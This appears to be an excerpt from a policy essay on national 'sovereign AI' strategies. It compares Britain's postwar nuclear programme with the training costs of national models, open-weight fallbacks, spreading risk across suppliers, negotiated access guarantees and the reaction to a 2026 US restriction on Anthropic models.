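British scientists helped build the wartime atomic bomb, but an American law of August 1946 stopped the United States from sharing nuclear-weapons information even with Britain. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947. It had spent about £100 million by the time Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, and it tested a bomb in October 1952. British leaders hoped the bomb would restore cooperation with the United States. A month later the United States tested a thermonuclear device,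 which put Britain years behind again.

The British cabinet approved a hydrogen bomb in July 1954, and the first successful test followed in November 1957. Britain and the United States signed a new cooperation agreement in July 1958. After the United States ended nuclear cooperation in 1946, Britain had needed six years to build an atomic bomb and 12 to regain access to American work. *The Economist*'s article in The Straits Times uses the case to argue that control over a technology depends partly on whether others can develop it independently. British weapons were one reason for the agreement. Another was the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which made Washington keener to work with its allies.

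Cooperation with the United States made Britain dependent in a new way. Britain had planned to keep its bombers useful with Skybolt, an American missile, and had no replacement ready when the United States cancelled it in 1962. Britain then bought American Polaris missiles under an agreement signed in April 1963.

A country that trains its own AI model could match the capability it was denied just as the holder moves on to a better one, as happened to Britain with the atomic bomb in 1952. It might also gain less than Britain did, because a few atomic bombs could do terrible harm whatever weapons the United States had, while a second-best model may be of little use against an attacker with the best one.

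### Training a national model

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates by Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. On that trend, a single large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The chips and buildings cost more. A cluster of 100,000 chips requires $3–5 billion of capital and draws 130–180 megawatts, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion.

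Matching an older model gets cheaper over time because better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year, but a new frontier model would by then cost $2.4 billion. A country with a steady budget can keep reproducing older models, but to avoid falling further behind, it would have to increase its spending as fast as the leaders do.

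South Korea's A.X K1 is one of the larger national attempts to build an AI model. According to CNAS, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained it from scratch in about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. It has 519 billion weights, of which it uses 33 billion for each token, and its training data contained about 10 trillion tokens. If the model saw the data once, the common rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token gives about 2 × 10^24 operations, a tenth as many as the largest Chinese training runs used.

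CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that about two-thirds of national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion weights, and that all of them lag far behind the frontier. They can still be useful: the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than one of Meta's models.

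CNAS tracks 184 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in 67 countries. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the money governments have disclosed, although the totals mix stated intentions with signed contracts and actual spending. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and about half of all projects have a known American partner.

| | Main elements | Remaining dependence |
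|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024; Falcon open-weight models; plans for a five-gigawatt campus | American chips and export conditions |
| EU | Target of €200 billion; four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips; electricity at about twice American prices |
| India | 11 projects; Sarvam models in Indian languages; a supercomputer financed by the UAE | Foreign chips and capital |
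| Japan | Selected domestic models and computing as a fallback | Global supply chains |

The European sites would together hold at most about 500,000 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. The UAE had already given up Chinese equipment for Washington. Its spending bought it a large position in AI infrastructure but little independence from the United States.

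CNAS concludes that a national data centre only moves a country's dependence from American cloud companies to American chipmakers. That still helps a country worried about a sudden cut-off, because installed chips keep working even if Nvidia refuses to sell more. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that many projects don't achieve even this, because foreign governments choose how to configure the system while the cloud service and the models remain under American control.

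### Running open models at home

Hosting an open-weight model on domestic servers costs far less than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a small state could run open or licensed models for its government and critical infrastructure for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would add a few million, and testing models and training staff would add tens of millions a year.

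If each chip costs the same as in a large cluster, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3 would cost $2–3 million. A budget of $100 million would then pay for 30 to 50 copies, before electricity and staff. That could keep a small country's essential services going, but not all of its businesses.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights of open models themselves and to practise switching to them. They think much routine cyber defence, such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code, doesn't need a frontier model. They also warn against relying on a website or cloud company to supply the weights later. The weights might no longer be available by the time a crisis comes. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly defended open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic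 were making the opposite case to policymakers.

### Several suppliers and shared machines

A customer can also reduce its exposure by using several hosted models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and an open-weight fallback. The nationality of the suppliers can matter more than their number. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of failing in a given year for its own reasons, and each producer government has a 10% chance of ordering a cut-off. A customer with two American suppliers has about a 10% chance of losing both, almost entirely because the American government might cut off both at once. With one American and one Chinese supplier, the chance falls to about 2%.

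This assumes that the two governments act independently. In a serious dispute, Washington might cut off access to American models and press the same customer to stop using Chinese ones. Many ministries also wouldn't trust a hosted Chinese service with their code, which is why the open-weight fallback matters.

States can share the cost of these arrangements, as with Europe's planned sites. *The Economist* urges Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to combine their efforts rather than duplicate them. A shared computer is more affordable, but each partner depends on the others. India's new supercomputer runs on American chips bought with Emirati money, so two foreign governments have some influence over its future.

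### Negotiated guarantees

None of these options gives a state the newest American models, so Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiating for continued access. They want producer states to publish their criteria for restrictions, consult allies in advance, exempt allied defenders and offer remedies if access fails.

Three months' advance notice would by itself reduce a user's loss from 50 to 8, as a licence with three months left did in the earlier example. But no private contract could have delayed the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, so a customer needs the promise of notice from the government that can give such an order, not just from Anthropic.

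Washington could include such promises in an existing export programme. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) reports that in April the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to apply for federal support to sell chips, cloud services and models abroad as a package. CNAS thinks the programme's success may depend on whether it addresses the demand for sovereignty. A guarantee written into these packages would give buyers a specific commitment to cite if Washington broke it.

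A president could still set the guarantee aside by letter. It would be more credible if the United States would lose something by breaking it, such as access to a partner's data centres or to machines that American chipmakers need. The states with the most to offer could therefore get the best guarantees, while a small country with greater need might get nothing.

### Ownership or access

After the June order, some companies concluded that relying on foreign models was itself the problem. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) quotes Pankit Desai of the Indian security company Sequretek, who called the order a wake-up call because foreign suppliers can stop access at any time. CNAS finds similar fears behind the growing number of models that governments train from scratch. On this view, a guarantee of access depends on the government that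 gives it, so a country is safer with its own model, which keeps running whatever Washington decides.

Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the developer Sakana AI, argues in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* (2026) that governments are wrong to focus on owning AI models. Leads disappear within months, Ito argues, so a country gains more from being able to test many models and switch between them. Threatening to restrict any one model gives much less leverage over a country that can switch easily. Ito's company could gain from a market in which customers combine models, but the United States Studies Centre reaches a similar conclusion about Australia. It notes that France, the UAE, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have all invested in domestic AI without producing a model comparable to the leaders'.

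The two sides are partly talking about different things, since a state can own a fallback without owning a frontier model. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $2 billion without a fallback and $500 million with a tested open model on its own servers. A fallback that costs $100 million a year is worth having if the chance of a cut-off in any year is above about 7%. A national frontier model at $3 billion a year would cost more than it saved even if a cut-off were certain.

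That calculation leaves out any earnings or bargaining power a national programme might bring. The British nuclear case is the best argument for spending more than insurance alone would justify, because Britain's own weapons helped it regain American cooperation. But Britain could match each generation of weapons within several years and then stop. For most countries, the cost of keeping a model at the frontier would more than double every year, so they would do better to own a fallback and negotiate for access to frontier models.

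### The Chokepoint Trap

Most of this advice addresses one country at a time. "The Chokepoint Trap", a November 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Yeling Tan, examines what happens when many countries follow it at once. As Farrell summarises the argument in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, a post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, governments concentrate on which chokepoints they and their rivals hold, and neglect how others will respond. The result is a security dilemma, in which one country's attempt to make itself safer frightens others into doing the same, and all of them end up less secure.

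Their main evidence is China's control over rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. They argue that Chinese leaders built this power because they believed the United States could use global networks against China, which had no way to respond. The institutions China created for this purpose closely resemble American ones. Froman reports that the threat of Chinese restrictions helped make Washington retreat from a 145% tariff in 2025. An American policy meant to preserve an advantage had thus contributed to China's leverage over the United States.

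Some ways of reducing dependence on AI are more likely than others to leave other countries exposed. A ministry that stores a copy of Kimi K3 takes nothing away from anyone else. But after the June order, a government minister told the House of Lords that Britain wanted to offer technologies "that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Such technologies would help Britain bargain for access, but they would also be chokepoints, giving other countries reason to protect themselves from Britain.

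Farrell, Newman and Tan think that even defensive measures can alarm a rival by removing a threat it was counting on. This matters more between the United States and China than between Washington and a small ally. Washington would lose some influence if Switzerland could manage without American models, but would hardly feel threatened.

### What changed after June 2026

There was much talk of independence after the June order, but there are few signs so far that anyone left. Woodward and Rogoyski report a warning from French president Emmanuel Macron that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. CNAS counted 51 new sovereign AI projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, which was still more than in all of 2024. That surge was under way by late 2025, and the data stop in June, so the order can't explain it.

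India responded mostly with plans. Das and Aryan report that officials intended to raise the matter through diplomatic channels. The government also wanted a much larger budget for the next phase of its national AI programme, which it had been seeking since before the order. A week before the order, Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT services company, had announced a deal for 50,000 Claude licences. An executive at another Indian security company said that losing the models would lengthen software repairs from hours to weeks. That was probably an exaggeration for most companies, because Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout.

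The interruption was also too short and too narrow to force many customers to switch providers. TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* notes that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which limited the immediate harm. Its experts advised companies to design systems that can switch between models, but this doesn't show that companies did so. The foreign organisations still waiting for Mythos 5 in July had a stronger reason to seek alternatives.

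Britain had started expanding its computing power well before June. Its public AI capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (a measure of computing speed) in the year after January 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski note that its main AI supercomputer still draws only about 5 megawatts, and that a new £750 million national machine is not due until 2030. They conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is more diplomatic than technical.

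Some of the clearest changes increased reliance on American companies. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, added Mythos 5 to the OpenAI models it was already testing. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is a better example of leaving a supplier, but the Pentagon could turn to other American suppliers.

Nobody appears to have published how many foreign customers moved their work to other models after June, or how many tested a fallback. Companies may have done either without announcing it. Large public projects also take years to show results, so the lack of visible change after five months is only weak evidence that dependent states will stay.

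### Whether exit is fast enough

Dependent states can replace an AI capability at a fixed level much faster than Europe replaced GPS. Europe had to build its own satellites, but a ministry with suitable chips can download a model only months behind the frontier.

However, no country outside the two producers is close to doing without frontier models. In the earlier example, the holder's model was worth 100 a month and the fallback 80. A user with no fallback prepared would lose 100 a month until it got one working, so at even odds of a cut-off it would concede up to 50 a month to prevent the cut-off. Once it has tested the fallback, it would lose only 20 a month and concede at most 10. If both models then improve at the same pace, that limit stays at 10. Preparation has removed four-fifths of the leverage, and more preparation of the same kind won't remove the rest.

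The ability to leave a provider therefore limits the provider's leverage but does not end it. The limit is tightest for work that an older model does well. Leverage can be greater over defenders who need the newest model because their attackers may have it. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar point about export controls, which they say may eventually fail, but slowly.

A holder that wants one large concession may not mind if users become less dependent over several years. Washington, for example, could make a demand, restore access once it was met, and accept that its customers would be better prepared next time. But if a holder wants to keep its leverage, it has to threaten rarely, because each threat gives users a reason to pay for a fallback they had been putting off. The June order gave them that reason even though it came with no demand.
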